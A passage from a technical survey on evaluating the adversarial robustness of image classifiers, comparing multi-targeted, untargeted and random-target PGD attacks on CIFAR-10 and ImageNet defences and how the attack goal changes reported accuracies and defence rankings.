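A multi-targeted attack that makes $N$ restarts of $K$ steps against each of the $C-1$ wrong classes computes up to $K\times N\times(C-1)$ gradients per image. Qin and colleagues used 200 steps and 20 restarts, which comes to 36,000 gradients for a CIFAR-10 image and almost four million for an ImageNet image. They left the attack out of their ImageNet results because, they said, it could take several days even on 50 graphics processors. A fair comparison with ordinary PGD should give both attacks the same total number of gradients, so Gowal and colleagues divided the restarts among the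 targets. On CIFAR-10, 180 restarts of PGD corresponded to 20 for each of the nine wrong classes.

They also proposed targeting only the $T$ wrong classes that have the highest logits on the unaltered image, so that computing time depends on $T$, not the total number of classes. Gao and colleagues save more time by attacking a few of these classes in order of their scores and stopping at the first success. Together, the selection and the early stop reduced computing time by 76% on CIFAR-10 and by 98.5% on CIFAR-100. Stopping early saves no time on an image that withstands every attempt, since the attack has to try every class on its list.

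Choosing target classes by logit is much better than choosing them at random if the reachable classes tend to rank high. For their best and worst cases on ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner tried 100 random target classes per image. If an image has five reachable labels out of 999, a random sample of 100 has a 59% chance of missing all five.

However, the shortcut loses the guarantee even on a linear model, because a class's logit on the unaltered image shows how far it has to rise but not how fast a perturbation can raise it. Suppose class 1 in the worked example had started 0.9 behind instead of 1. It would then rank first among the wrong classes, so an attack with $T=1$ would target it and fail, even though targeting class 2 would still succeed.

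Melamed and colleagues worked out a better ranking for linear models. To reach class $i$, the attacker has to close the gap $z_y-z_i$. The fastest way is to move in the direction of $w_i-w_y$, which closes the gap at a rate equal to the length of that vector. The distance to class $i$ is therefore

$$\frac{z_y-z_i}{\|w_i-w_y\|_2}$$

and the best target is the class with the smallest distance. In the worked example both gaps are 1 and the rates are 0.5 and 1.2, so class 1 is 2 units away and class 2 is 0.83. With a radius of 1, only class 2 is within reach. The formula applies to Euclidean distance. When the limit is on each pixel value separately, the sum of the absolute weights takes the place of the length, as in the formula for the end point of a run.

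For a neural network, their attack replaces the weights with the gradients of the logits at the unaltered image. It uses the ratio to compute a distance for each of the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, then targets the nine with the smallest distances. They compared it with AutoAttack, whose targeted attacks use the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. On one ImageNet photograph where AutoAttack failed, the target class that worked ranked 18th by logit, and on another it ranked 52nd.

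Such images are rare, at least on the five robust ImageNet models tested. The new ranking lowered adversarial accuracy on these models by between 0.02 and 0.06 percentage points, or one to three images out of 5,000. On the most accurate model, adversarial accuracy fell from 59.90% to 59.84%, and computing the ratio for all classes instead of the first 100 did not lower it further. The classes with the nine highest logits therefore seem to be a good choice of targets on these models. But both attacks tried only nine targets per image, so neither can detect an image that is vulnerable only to an attack targeting one of the other 990 classes.

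## The same CIFAR-10 models under different attack goals

The multi-targeted attack has a guarantee on linear models, but determining which attack finds more errors on a trained network requires an experiment. The cleanest experiments keep the network, the images and the perturbation radius fixed and change the attack's goal. Qin and colleagues published an early experiment of this kind in 2019, and changing the goal changed the ranking of the defences they compared.

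### A different goal, a different ranking

"Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization" introduces a defence called the local linearity regularizer (LLR) and compares it with adversarial training, TRADES and CURE, an older method that penalises the curvature of the loss. Training with LLR involves searching the allowed range around each image for the point where the loss differs most from a linear prediction based on the gradient at the unaltered image. LLR penalises both that difference and the change in loss that the gradient predicts there, which favours a loss that is nearly linear and nearly flat around each image.

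The table gives their results for Wide-ResNet-40-8, a 40-layer network, at a radius of 8/255 on the full test set. All four networks used softplus activations, a smooth substitute for the usual ReLU, $\max(0,x)$. The 20-step column shows results for an untargeted attack that took little compute and was common at the time.

| Training method | Clean | 20-step | Untargeted | Multi-targeted | Drop from untargeted to multi-targeted |
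|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 57.94% | 55.26% | 49.79% | 5.47 points |
| LLR | 86.28% | 56.44% | 54.95% | 52.81% | 2.14 points |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 51.65% | 50.53% | 1.12 points |
| CURE | 84.45% | 49.41% | 47.69% | 45.51% | 2.18 points |

Adversarial training is slightly ahead of LLR and well ahead of TRADES under the untargeted attack, but behind both under the multi-targeted attack. Its accuracy drops by 5.47 points, so the multi-targeted attack broke at least 547 images on which 20 untargeted searches had failed. That is about a tenth of the 5,526 images that had counted as robust. The corresponding share is 3.9% for LLR and 2.2% for TRADES.

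Some differences in the table are too small to rank two methods. With 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference between two such accuracies is at most about 0.7 points. Adversarial training's 0.31-point lead over LLR is therefore negligible, and TRADES's 0.74-point lead over adversarial training under the multi-targeted attack is nearly negligible. LLR's 3.02-point lead over adversarial training is well outside the sampling error.

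The reversal also appeared on other networks. On the smaller Wide-ResNet-28-8, switching from the untargeted to the multi-targeted attack lowered adversarial training from 53.96% to 48.79%, LLR from 52.99% to 51.13% and TRADES from 50.46% to 49.48%, so adversarial training again went from first of the three to last. On the larger network with ReLU activations, adversarial training scored 52.34% and TRADES 51.76% under the untargeted attack, but 46.89% and 50.84% under the multi-targeted one.

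The attack goal also changed how much progress the researchers appeared to have made. Under the untargeted attack, their smaller adversarially trained network beat the one published by Mądry and colleagues by 8.04 points, which they attributed largely to a better learning-rate schedule. Under the multi-targeted attack, the lead was 4.25 points, about half as large.

### Why the drops differ

Qin and colleagues suggested that the large drop could indicate some gradient masking in ordinary adversarial training. LLR makes the loss surface close to linear, and on a perfectly linear surface a single gradient step would find the worst input. A weak attack on an LLR network should therefore be almost as effective as a strong one.

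This need not contradict the linear-model theorem, which guarantees the multi-targeted attack an advantage when logits are linear. LLR acts on the loss, and a network with linear logits can still have a loss that bends, like the V-shaped margin loss in the one-input example. Cross-entropy curves in much the same place, and LLR would penalise that curve. With fewer such bends, an untargeted search has fewer chances to climb the wrong side.

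Linearity cannot be the whole explanation, though, because TRADES has no explicit penalty on non-linearity and had an even smaller drop than LLR. The size of the drop is also a poor gauge of masking. A large drop shows that the untargeted attack missed many errors, but not why it missed them. The drop can also be zero when masking is severe. On networks trained with only one or two PGD steps, the untargeted attack already reduced accuracy to 0.00%, so the multi-targeted attack could not lower it further.

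The table alone also cannot separate the effect of the attack's goal from the effects of more searches and a different step size. The multi-targeted attack made 20 restarts for each of the nine wrong classes, while the untargeted attack made 20 in total, so the multi-targeted attack had up to nine times as many gradients per image. The untargeted attack also reduced its step size twice during each run, while the multi-targeted attack kept it constant.

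### A larger drop on a stronger network

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, found a similar pattern on a network that was stronger for its time. They added unlabelled images from the web to adversarial training and used an ordinary classifier to label them. Their best network, which had 106 layers, reached 63.65% accuracy at 8/255 under a 20-step attack. Untargeted PGD with 200 steps and 20 restarts lowered this by 2.55 points to 61.10%, and the multi-targeted attack with 200 steps and 20 restarts per class lowered it by another 4.80 points to 56.30%.

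Extra computation alone probably doesn't explain those 4.80 points. The researchers also tried untargeted PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, which takes up to 100,000 gradients per image, almost three times as many as the multi-targeted attack used. It was slightly weaker than untargeted PGD with 200 steps and 20 restarts.

Their results also show what a weak evaluation can do to a comparison between training sets. With a 34-layer network and 200,000 web images, their method beat TRADES by 5.07 points under the 20-step attack but by only 0.77 under the multi-targeted one. With 500,000 web images, many of which did not belong to any CIFAR-10 class, it beat TRADES by 0.93 points under the 20-step attack and lost to it by 3.59 under the multi-targeted attack. Someone choosing a training set by the 20-step figure would have thought the larger collection an improvement on TRADES. (Here the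 number of steps and the goal both changed, so the goal cannot take all the blame.)

Uesato and colleagues then tested their best network for gradient masking with SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs instead of computing it. Accuracy under SPSA was 64.9%, higher than under untargeted PGD, so the test showed no sign of masking, even though untargeted PGD was missing hundreds of errors. Both attacks have the same untargeted goal, so comparing them can easily fail to reveal errors that both miss.

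They also plotted the loss around four images that only the multi-targeted attack had broken. The surfaces were rather smooth, but across much of the allowed range the slope led PGD away from the error. This is the wrong-side-of-the-V failure on a real network, and it does not require masked gradients. On some other images, repeated restarts ended at noticeably different losses, which they took as evidence of masking. Both failures can evidently occur in one network, and the drop in accuracy includes both.

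### Equal computation

Gowal and colleagues tested whether the multi-targeted attack does better than untargeted PGD only because it searches more. They gave both attacks the same number of gradient evaluations, which on CIFAR-10 was enough for 180 restarts of 1,000 steps. The comparison slightly favoured untargeted PGD, because they tuned its optimizer, step size and loss for each model but used fixed settings for the multi-targeted attack.

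In the last column of the table, an image counts as robust only if it survived both attacks and a third that alternated between their losses. MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits, also has ten classes. Its radius of 0.3 is on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | Radius | Gradients per image | Untargeted PGD | Multi-targeted | All attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 180,000 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% |
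| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 0.031 | 180,000 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.05% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 0.3 | 1,800,000 | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.18% |

On CIFAR-10, the multi-targeted attack still outperforms untargeted PGD, by 0.46 points on the Mądry network and 0.63 on the TRADES network. The combined results of the three attacks make these small differences more convincing. Of the images that at least one attack broke, the multi-targeted attack missed only two on each network, while untargeted PGD missed 48 on the Mądry network and 65 on the TRADES network. The multi-targeted attack therefore found nearly all the errors that untargeted PGD found, plus several dozen that PGD missed even with 180 restarts.

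Extra computation probably accounts for part of the drops that Qin and colleagues measured. They gave the multi-targeted attack nine times as many gradients and found drops of 1.38 points on a published Mądry network and 0.83 on the published TRADES network, compared with 0.46 and 0.63 here. The comparison is not exact because Mądry's group released more than one network and the radius for TRADES differed slightly.

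Neither of the two CIFAR-10 networks in the table shows a drop of five points, so these figures don't show how much of the largest drops would remain at equal computation. Gowal and colleagues also ran shorter tests on two more networks. One was the 106-layer network trained with web images, and the other they trained adversarially with the learning-rate schedule from TRADES, much as Qin and colleagues had done. At equal computation, the multi-targeted attack was stronger on all four networks. Even with one restart per target, it beat untargeted PGD with hundreds of restarts.

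In the same tests they varied the number of target classes, giving untargeted PGD 20 more restarts for each class they added. Targeting the two wrong classes with the highest logits was enough to clearly beat untargeted PGD on every network except the Mądry one. The untargeted results hardly changed as the restarts increased. This is the pattern to expect if, on some images, almost every starting point leads the attack uphill towards a class it cannot reach.

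### The exception on MNIST

On MNIST, by contrast, untargeted PGD was slightly stronger than the multi-targeted attack, leaving an accuracy of 88.21% compared with 88.43%. Of the images on which at least one attack succeeded, untargeted PGD missed three and the multi-targeted attack missed 25.

Gowal and colleagues explain this by the shape of the logits. Within the allowed range, the MNIST network is much less linear than the CIFAR-10 networks, so a search towards a class it could reach can still get stuck on a local peak. The way around this is to restart from another point. Untargeted PGD uses all 1,800 restarts on one loss, while the multi-targeted attack has only 200 for each class.

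The other MNIST tests support this explanation. On the two large networks where the multi-targeted attack had done worse, increasing its restarts from 20 to 180 per class brought it to within 0.1 points of untargeted PGD. The attack had needed more restarts, which took nine times the computation. With a fixed amount of computation, targeting each class separately therefore leaves fewer restarts for each target, and the best balance depends on the network.

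### Which wrong classes an untargeted attack reaches

Untargeted attacks may miss errors because they head for the wrong class, so it is useful to know which classes they reach. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) recorded these classes for 19 published CIFAR-10 networks trained to withstand attacks, in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*. They ran automatic PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that sets its own step size, as an untargeted attack with 100 steps at 8/255. The attack maximised the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), a margin loss rescaled so that multiplying all the logits by a constant has no effect.

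The errors were concentrated in a few wrong labels, mostly between pairs of classes. On average, the networks classified 243 of the 1,000 cat images as dogs and 243 dog images as cats. They classified cars as trucks 135 times and as deer four times. Planes and ships were another pair, perhaps because their backgrounds are similar. Summing the published averages shows that the three most common wrong labels for each class account for about 73% of all errors, compared with 33% if the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels.

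The networks also tended to fail on the same images. Excluding two networks with negligible robustness, the remaining 17 all misclassified the same 2,471 of the 10,000 attacked images and all classified the same 3,319 correctly.

A concentration of errors does not prove that the attack missed anything. Cats resemble dogs, so even a perfect attack that stopped at the nearest error would turn many cats into dogs. The concentration does help explain why targeting only the two most likely classes already worked so well for Gowal and colleagues.

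Schwinn and colleagues then tested whether a wider spread of classes would expose more errors. Their loss, Jitter, rescales the logits, measures the distance between the resulting probabilities and the correct answer, and adds random noise to the probabilities at every step so that the search tries other directions. Jitter is still untargeted, and it lowered accuracy more than cross-entropy, the margin loss and the DLR loss on all 19 networks. The median improvement over the best of those three was 0.52 points, and the largest was 13.8.

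Only part of this gain comes from reaching more classes. On the network with the 13.8-point improvement, whose logits were all close to zero, rescaling alone cut the accuracy from 52.34% to 18.29%, and the noise then cut it from 18.13% to 7.54%. A second network gives better evidence about the effect of reaching more classes. On it, the attack with the DLR loss never caused an image to be misclassified as a car or a truck, and it left an accuracy of 51.29%. Jitter reached many more classes and left 47.85%. Without the noise, Jitter's loss left an accuracy more than three points higher, so the noise made most of the difference on this network.

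The study used only untargeted attacks, so it does not measure how many errors a multi-targeted attack would have added on the 19 networks. Croce and Hein made such a comparison when they introduced AutoAttack.

### A better untargeted attack closes most of the gap

Jitter suggests that an untargeted attack can recover some of the errors it misses without naming any targets. In 2020, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, tested a different improvement and, usefully, ran it both with and without targets. Their guided adversarial margin attack (GAMA) maximises

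$$\max_{j\neq y}p_j(x+\delta)-p_y(x+\delta)+\lambda\,\|p(x+\delta)-p(x)\|_2^2$$

where $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities for an image $x$. The first two terms are the margin loss, computed on probabilities instead of logits. The last term rewards any change in the probabilities, whichever class gains. It smooths the loss at the beginning of the search, and the attack lowers its weight λ steadily to zero so that the search ends on the margin alone. The multi-targeted variant, GAMA-MT, replaces the maximum with one fixed wrong class and runs once for each of the five likeliest.

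Sriramanan and colleagues ran the untargeted attacks with five restarts and the multi-targeted ones with five targets, at 100 steps per run, so every attack had 500 steps in total. The table shows five of their ten networks. The radius was 8/255, except for TRADES, where it was 0.031.

| Network | APGD with DLR loss, untargeted | GAMA, untargeted | Multi-targeted | GAMA-MT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
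| TRADES, Wide-ResNet-34-10 | 54.04% | 53.17% | 53.32% | 53.09% |
| Adversarial training, Wide-ResNet-34-20 | 55.70% | 53.64% | 53.59% | 53.45% |
| Adversarial training, ResNet-50 | 52.64% | 49.81% | 49.76% | 49.41% |
| Single-step adversarial training, ResNet-18 | 46.64% | 43.65% | 43.65% | 43.33% |
| Training with extra data, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 60.64% | 59.65% | 59.86% | 59.56% |

Whether the multi-targeted attack is stronger than an untargeted one depends on which untargeted attack it is compared with. It looks much stronger than APGD with the DLR loss, leaving accuracy 0.72 to 2.99 points lower on all ten networks. But it has no clear advantage over untargeted GAMA, as it is stronger on five networks, weaker on four and level on one.

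GAMA and GAMA-MT are a fairer comparison because they differ in little except the goal. GAMA-MT gives lower accuracy on all ten networks, by 0.08 to 0.40 points. These differences are much smaller than the five points that Qin and colleagues reported. With 20 restarts, GAMA-MT reduced the TRADES network's accuracy to 53.01%, 0.06 points below the figure that Gowal and colleagues had reached in 2019 with an ordinary margin.

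This result shows that part of the 2019 drop came from untargeted searches that were weaker than they needed to be. Specifying target classes was an effective way to strengthen those searches, but not the only one.

### More recent networks

The figures from 2019 and 2020 are now mainly of historical interest, because CIFAR-10 networks have become considerably more robust. Several recent papers vary something other than the attack goal. For example, *MOS-Attack* (2025) combines eight versions of automatic PGD that differ in their losses, and tests them on 12 CIFAR-10 networks.

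*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) measures robust accuracy with a targeted PGD attack of 100 steps at 8/255. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 61.6%, while a network with ordinary training on a specially filtered set of images scored 2.0%. No plausible change of attack goal would reverse a difference that large. However, the 61.6% is not comparable to an untargeted figure from another paper, because a targeted attack that does not try every wrong label can give an accuracy well above the true value.

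The attacker's goal can also affect comparisons between attacks. *GuidedRay* (2026) studies attackers who see only the predicted label and must find adversarial examples through repeated queries. With 1,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10, the untargeted version of its attack had a success rate of 28.5%, compared with 23.0% for RayS, an older attack. Its advantage was greater in targeted attacks, where the attacker needs a direction that leads to one particular class.

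*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence on what extra targets add on a modern network. It evaluates the ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 networks on the RobustBench leaderboard with a new untargeted attack, the probability margin attack. Like GAMA, this attack uses the difference between two probabilities. For the first quarter of its 100 steps, it either only raises the probability of the leading wrong class or only lowers that of the correct class. It then maximises the full difference for the remaining steps.

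This attack left accuracies of 64.69% to 71.10%. The researchers then added a multi-targeted attack on the nine wrong classes and counted the worst result for each image. This lowered the accuracies by another 0.05 to 0.52 points, and by less than a quarter of a point on nine of the ten networks. Improving the untargeted attack had made a far larger difference on these networks. Replacing ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy loss with the new untargeted attack had lowered the accuracies by 2.06 to 6.53 points.

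Targeting still helped when Xie and colleagues paired their own attack with others. The multi-targeted attack lowered accuracy more than any other partner they tried, and they recommend that pair for testing new defences. The comparison is uneven, though, because the multi-targeted attack had 900 steps and most of the untargeted partners had 100.

An untargeted and a multi-targeted attack can agree to within a fraction of a point and still overestimate the true robust accuracy. Xie and colleagues partially tested how close such figures are by running a combination of 17 attacks. On nine of the networks, the other attacks lowered the accuracy by less than 0.1 points beyond the recommended pair. On the tenth, the accuracy fell from 67.91% to 67.07%, so 84 images that had withstood both the untargeted and the nine-target attack were not robust. The results for all ten networks are still only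 upper bounds, even where the attacks agree, because all 17 attacks use gradients and could miss the same errors.

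## Random targets or any wrong label on ImageNet

Changing the attack's goal moved adversarial accuracy by a few percentage points on CIFAR-10, but it can move it by more than thirty on ImageNet, because an attack on one random target leaves 998 other wrong labels untried. Even so, leading ImageNet defences of 2018 reported their accuracy against random targets, at a perturbation radius of 16/255. When other researchers ran untargeted attacks on one of these defended networks, it classified fewer than one in twelve images correctly.

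### How random targets became the convention

Many ImageNet classes differ only slightly. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) noted that untargeted attacks can therefore produce "uninteresting misclassifications", such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They wanted more striking mistakes, so they targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability for each image, which could cause a dog to be classified as an aeroplane. They thought untargeted attacks were enough for MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose few classes are easy to tell apart.

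*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), by the same three researchers, gave another reason to avoid attacks that use the correct label. Networks trained on images attacked with the fast gradient sign method classified such images more accurately than unaltered ones. The researchers called this label leaking. A single step computed from the correct label changes the image in a simple, predictable way, and the network can learn to recognise the label from the change. The effect vanished with many-step attacks, so it isn't a reason to avoid untargeted PGD. A one-step untargeted attack can also avoid it by using the network's predicted label instead of the correct one.

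Their results also made targeted attacks look like the tougher test. At 16/255, a many-step attack towards the least likely class left an ordinary network with 0.7% accuracy, while an untargeted attack with the same number and size of steps left 25.9%. Any wrong label counts as success for an untargeted attack, so it must have missed adversarial examples on at least a quarter of the images. A better untargeted search avoids this problem. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reduced another ordinary network to 0.05% accuracy at a radius of only 2/255, using 50 steps of untargeted PGD.

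The recommendation that later papers cite comes from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Its attacks on ImageNet defences used a random target for each of 1,000 images, and it reports both the attack success rate and the accuracy. Its attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were untargeted. The paper argues that hitting a target is strictly harder and so a more meaningful measure of an attack, whereas an untargeted attack can succeed by getting a German shepherd classified as a Doberman, which may mean little. It adds that for defenders, the harder task is to withstand untargeted attacks.

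*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) applied the earlier paper's advice about attacks to a defence. It trained only on targeted attacks and reported every ImageNet accuracy against targeted attacks, citing that advice. The misreading is understandable, since a footnote in the earlier paper calls misclassification a less meaningful metric on ImageNet without limiting the remark to attacks. The best network scored 27.9% against attacks with a radius of up to 16/255 and at most ten steps, but *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) later reduced the defence's accuracy to 0.1% on a version of ImageNet with smaller images. By the end of 2018, the paper on the next major ImageNet defence described random targets as common protocol.

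### Which errors matter

The convention of using random targets on ImageNet has some merit, because a random target almost always belongs to a quite different kind of object from the one in the image, so a hit is nearly always a serious error. In an untargeted attack, confusing two breeds of sled dog counts the same as mistaking a dog for an aeroplane, even though confusing the breeds would harm few users and many people could not tell them apart either.

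A random target also leaves out nearly all the serious errors. If an attacker can reach ten seriously wrong labels for a photograph, the network is clearly unsafe on it, but a random target has only a 1% chance of being one of the ten. An evaluator who wants to ignore harmless confusions could list them, target every other wrong label, and count the network as failing if any of these attacks succeeds. The resulting accuracy would be at least as high as the true robust accuracy, and this method would address the objection about dog breeds. None of the ImageNet papers discussed here reports such a figure.

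It is also unclear how many untargeted errors are harmless. Kurakin and colleagues recorded top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the right label is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. Their untargeted attack at 16/255 cut an ordinary network's top-5 accuracy from 94.1% to 28.8%, while its top-1 accuracy under the attack was 25.9%. So on about 96% of the images that the network got wrong, the correct label had dropped out of the top five. If the attack had merely swapped each class with its nearest neighbour, the correct label would usually have stayed in the top five. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the attack went on raising the loss after the first error, and five similar dog breeds could fill all five places.

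### The denoising network at 16/255

The best-known results under the random-target convention come from *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* by Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), a different group from the Xie and colleagues who tested leaderboard networks in 2024. They saw that attacks produced strong activity in a network's feature maps, the grids of intermediate values it computes from an image, at positions that correspond to irrelevant parts of the image. They therefore added four denoising blocks to ResNet-152, a 152-layer network. For each position, a block takes a weighted average of the features at all positions, passes it through a small extra layer and adds the result to the original features.

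They trained the network on adversarial images made with 30 steps of PGD at 16/255, with random targets, using 128 GPUs. For testing, they attacked all 50,000 validation images, again drawing each target uniformly at random. They reported the network's accuracy rather than the attack's success rate, and counted any wrong label as an error, even if it wasn't the target.

| Network | Clean | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
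|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, adversarial training | 62.32% | 52.5% | – | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152 with denoising blocks | 65.30% | 55.7% | 45.5% | 42.6% |
| The same without the small extra layer | – | 52.1% | 36.8% | – |
| Larger network entered in a 2018 competition | – | 56.0% | 40.4% | – |

A dash means the paper gives no number in its text or tables. The abstract compares the 55.7% with 27.9% for adversarial logit pairing, also measured with ten steps. Most of that improvement came from better adversarial training, since the network without denoising blocks already reached 52.5%.

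The denoising network lost 10.2 points between 10 and 100 steps and only another 2.9 between 100 and 2,000. Xie and colleagues saw little further change between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. This levelling off suggests that the attack had found most of the errors it could find with the targets it was given. It doesn't show whether the attack would have succeeded with other target labels.

Both the number of steps and the step size change in the first part of the curve. The 10-step attack moved each pixel value by 1.6 units per step, while all the longer attacks moved it by 1 unit. Ten steps of 1.6 units cover 16 units, which is half the allowed range of 16 below the original value to 16 above, so a value that starts near the bottom cannot reach the top. With 100 steps of 1 unit, every value can cross the whole range. Some of the 10.2 points may therefore come from the longer reach and some from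 the finer steps or the greater number of gradients, but the data are not enough to tell how much each contributed.

The number of attack steps also affected comparisons between networks. Removing the small extra layer lowered accuracy by 3.6 points under 10 steps and by 8.7 under 100. The competition entry was 0.3 points ahead of the denoising ResNet-152 under 10 steps but 5.1 points behind it under 100. That entry won its contest with 50.6% accuracy against 48 attackers at an even larger radius of 32/255. The scoring was strict, because an image counted only if the network classified it correctly against all 48, but the attackers did not know the network and so had far less information than a white-box attack uses.

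### The same networks when any error counts

Qin and colleagues ran untargeted and random-targeted attacks on the two published ResNet-152 networks and on one they trained with their local linearity regularizer (LLR). They then trained all three kinds of network for a radius of 4/255 and repeated the tests. The first two columns of percentages are accuracies, and the last is the attack success rate.

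| Network | Radius | Clean | Untargeted | Random-target success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 16/255 | 64.10% | 6.30% | 40.00% |
| Denoising | 16/255 | 66.80% | 7.50% | 38.00% |
| LLR | 16/255 | 51.20% | 6.10% | 43.80% |
| Adversarial training | 4/255 | 69.20% | 39.70% | 0.50% |
| Denoising | 4/255 | 69.70% | 38.90% | 0.40% |
| LLR | 4/255 | 72.70% | 47.00% | 0.40% |

The denoising network thus has 42.6% accuracy in one paper and 7.5% in the other, at the same radius. Besides having a different goal, the search by Qin and colleagues used 20 restarts of 200 steps, a different loss and a different optimizer, and covered only the first 1,000 images. But their own two attacks used the same number of steps and restarts and the same step sizes, and the results still differed widely. The untargeted search left 92.5% of the images misclassified, while the search for a random label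 reached that label on 38%.

Both results can hold because reaching any wrong label is easier than reaching one drawn at random. The success rate multiplied by 999 estimates how many wrong labels the attack can reach on an average image, which is about 380 for the denoising network at 16/255. An attacker who can choose any wrong label will nearly always find one of these, but a label drawn at random is out of reach more often than not. When the attack misses its random label, the network often keeps its correct answer, and the image counts towards the 42.6% accuracy.

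The contrast is starker at 4/255. On the adversarially trained network, only five of the 1,000 random-targeted attacks succeeded. That 0.5% corresponds to about five reachable labels per image, though with so few successes, anything from about two to twelve would fit. The untargeted attack left 60.3% of the images misclassified. If all the reachable labels belong to those images, each has about eight on average. An untargeted attack can succeed with any of the eight, while a random-targeted attack has less than a 1% chance of being assigned one of them.

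The random-target success rate is of little use for comparing defences at this radius. It is 0.5%, 0.4% and 0.4% for the three networks, a difference of a single image, while untargeted accuracy puts LLR more than seven points ahead of the others. A simplified version of LLR, which penalised non-linearity only, had 41.3% untargeted accuracy, slightly better than adversarial training. Yet random-targeted attacks on it succeeded 1.9% of the time, almost four times as often. Fewer images were vulnerable, it seems, but the attacker had more labels to choose from on those that were. (The 1.6-point difference in untargeted accuracy is within the sampling error for 1,000 images.)

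At 16/255, all three untargeted figures are so close to zero that they hardly distinguish the networks, whereas the success rates of random-targeted attacks range from 38.0% to 43.8%. Qin and colleagues call the success rate especially important at this radius. The wider spread in success rates is a practical argument for random targets, but it depends on testing at a radius where an attack can already give almost every image some wrong label.

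### The advantage of denoising

Xie and colleagues found that denoising blocks raised accuracy by 3.2 points under 10 attack steps and by 3.4 points under 2,000. Both gains are well outside the sampling error for 50,000 images. Gowal and colleagues tested whether the lead held when any wrong label counted as an error. They attacked the same two networks and one of their own at 16/255, comparing untargeted PGD with the multi-targeted attack at equal computation.

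The multi-targeted attack was the stronger one on all three networks, even though it targeted only the two wrong classes with the highest logits, using 8,000 gradients per image. The denoising network and its baseline were about equally robust under this attack but differed under untargeted PGD.

Gowal and colleagues note in a footnote that their result does not necessarily contradict that of Xie and colleagues, who looked at random targets, because their own attack aims for any wrong label. Denoising could make a random label harder to reach without reducing the number of images on which some wrong label is reachable. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the denoising network has fewer reachable classes, which would also explain why untargeted PGD did relatively badly on it.

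The measurements by Qin and colleagues only weakly support this explanation. Random-targeted attacks succeeded on 38% of images for the denoising network and 40% for the baseline, a difference of 20 images that could easily be chance. In Xie and colleagues' results, the denoising network was already 3.0 points more accurate than the baseline on unaltered images. The 2,000-step attack lowered its accuracy by 22.7 points and the baseline's by 23.1, so almost all of its lead under attack was there before the attack. The denoising blocks seem to have made the adversarially trained network more accurate in general and only slightly harder to attack.

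### Whether 16/255 is too large

Kurakin and colleagues stopped at 16 units because, they wrote, people perceive changes up to that radius only as slight noise, if at all, and the attacks already caused many errors. Later ImageNet papers kept the limit. Qin and colleagues suspected that it was too large. In their example, a photograph of a bobsled, their attack at 16/255 erased the curb beside the bobsled and put faint shapes on the white background.

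The two observations concern different networks. Kurakin and colleagues attacked an ordinary network, which scattered noise can mislead. The bobsled attack was against a network trained to resist such noise, where a successful change tends to alter what the picture seems to show. Shafahi and colleagues also found on CIFAR-10 that when they allowed changes of up to 30/255 against adversarially trained networks, the attacked images came to resemble the classes that the networks mistook them for. A radius at which successful attacks on the networks of 2016 look like noise can therefore be large enough for attacks on a robust network to change what the image seems to show.

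Errors on this test are meaningful only if the original label remains right for every allowed change, which is doubtful if an attack can erase one object and sketch in another. Random-targeted attacks have the same problem because they allow the same changes. Still, there is little evidence that a radius of 16/255 is too large. Qin and colleagues showed altered versions of one photograph, ran no test with human viewers, and presented their view as a speculation that deserved debate. The untargeted accuracies below 8% are compatible with that view, but they could also occur if the radius were reasonable and the defences were poor.

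### The move to untargeted tests at 4/255

Researchers preferred random targets on ImageNet because untargeted attacks at 16/255 left defenders with almost no accuracy to report. Shafahi and colleagues said that researchers typically use smaller radii for untargeted attacks because these are harder to defend against. Random targets don't save computation, since an untargeted search can end at any of the 999 wrong labels and takes as many gradients as a targeted search of the same length.

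Shafahi and colleagues believed they were the first to train an ImageNet network to be robust against untargeted attacks. Their "free" method speeds up adversarial training by computing the gradients for the network's parameters and for the pixels in one pass. It trains on each batch several times in a row so that the attack can build up. Training a 50-layer network took about two days on four graphics processors. Kannan and colleagues had used 53 processors for about six days, and Xie and colleagues had used 128 processors.

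At 2/255, the best of these networks had 64.4% clean accuracy and 43.4% under 100 steps of untargeted PGD. At 4/255, the 50-layer network fell from 60.2% to 31.8%, and a 152-layer one from 64.4% to 36.0%. Going from 10 to 100 steps lowered accuracy by only about one point at this radius, compared with ten points for the denoising network at 16/255. One likely reason is that ten steps of 1 unit can cross the whole allowed range at 4/255, which is 8 units wide.

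Shafahi and colleagues described their results as competitive with those of Kannan and Xie. Their accuracy of about 40% can't be compared with the 35.8% of one of the earlier networks, because the first was measured against untargeted attacks at 2/255 and the second against random-targeted attacks at 16/255. The smaller radius makes the test easier and the untargeted goal makes it harder, and the two numbers don't show which effect is larger. Qin and colleagues' 47.0% for LLR is easier to compare with the 36.0%, because both are untargeted accuracies at 4/255, although the attacks and test images differ.

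### Practice in 2025 and 2026

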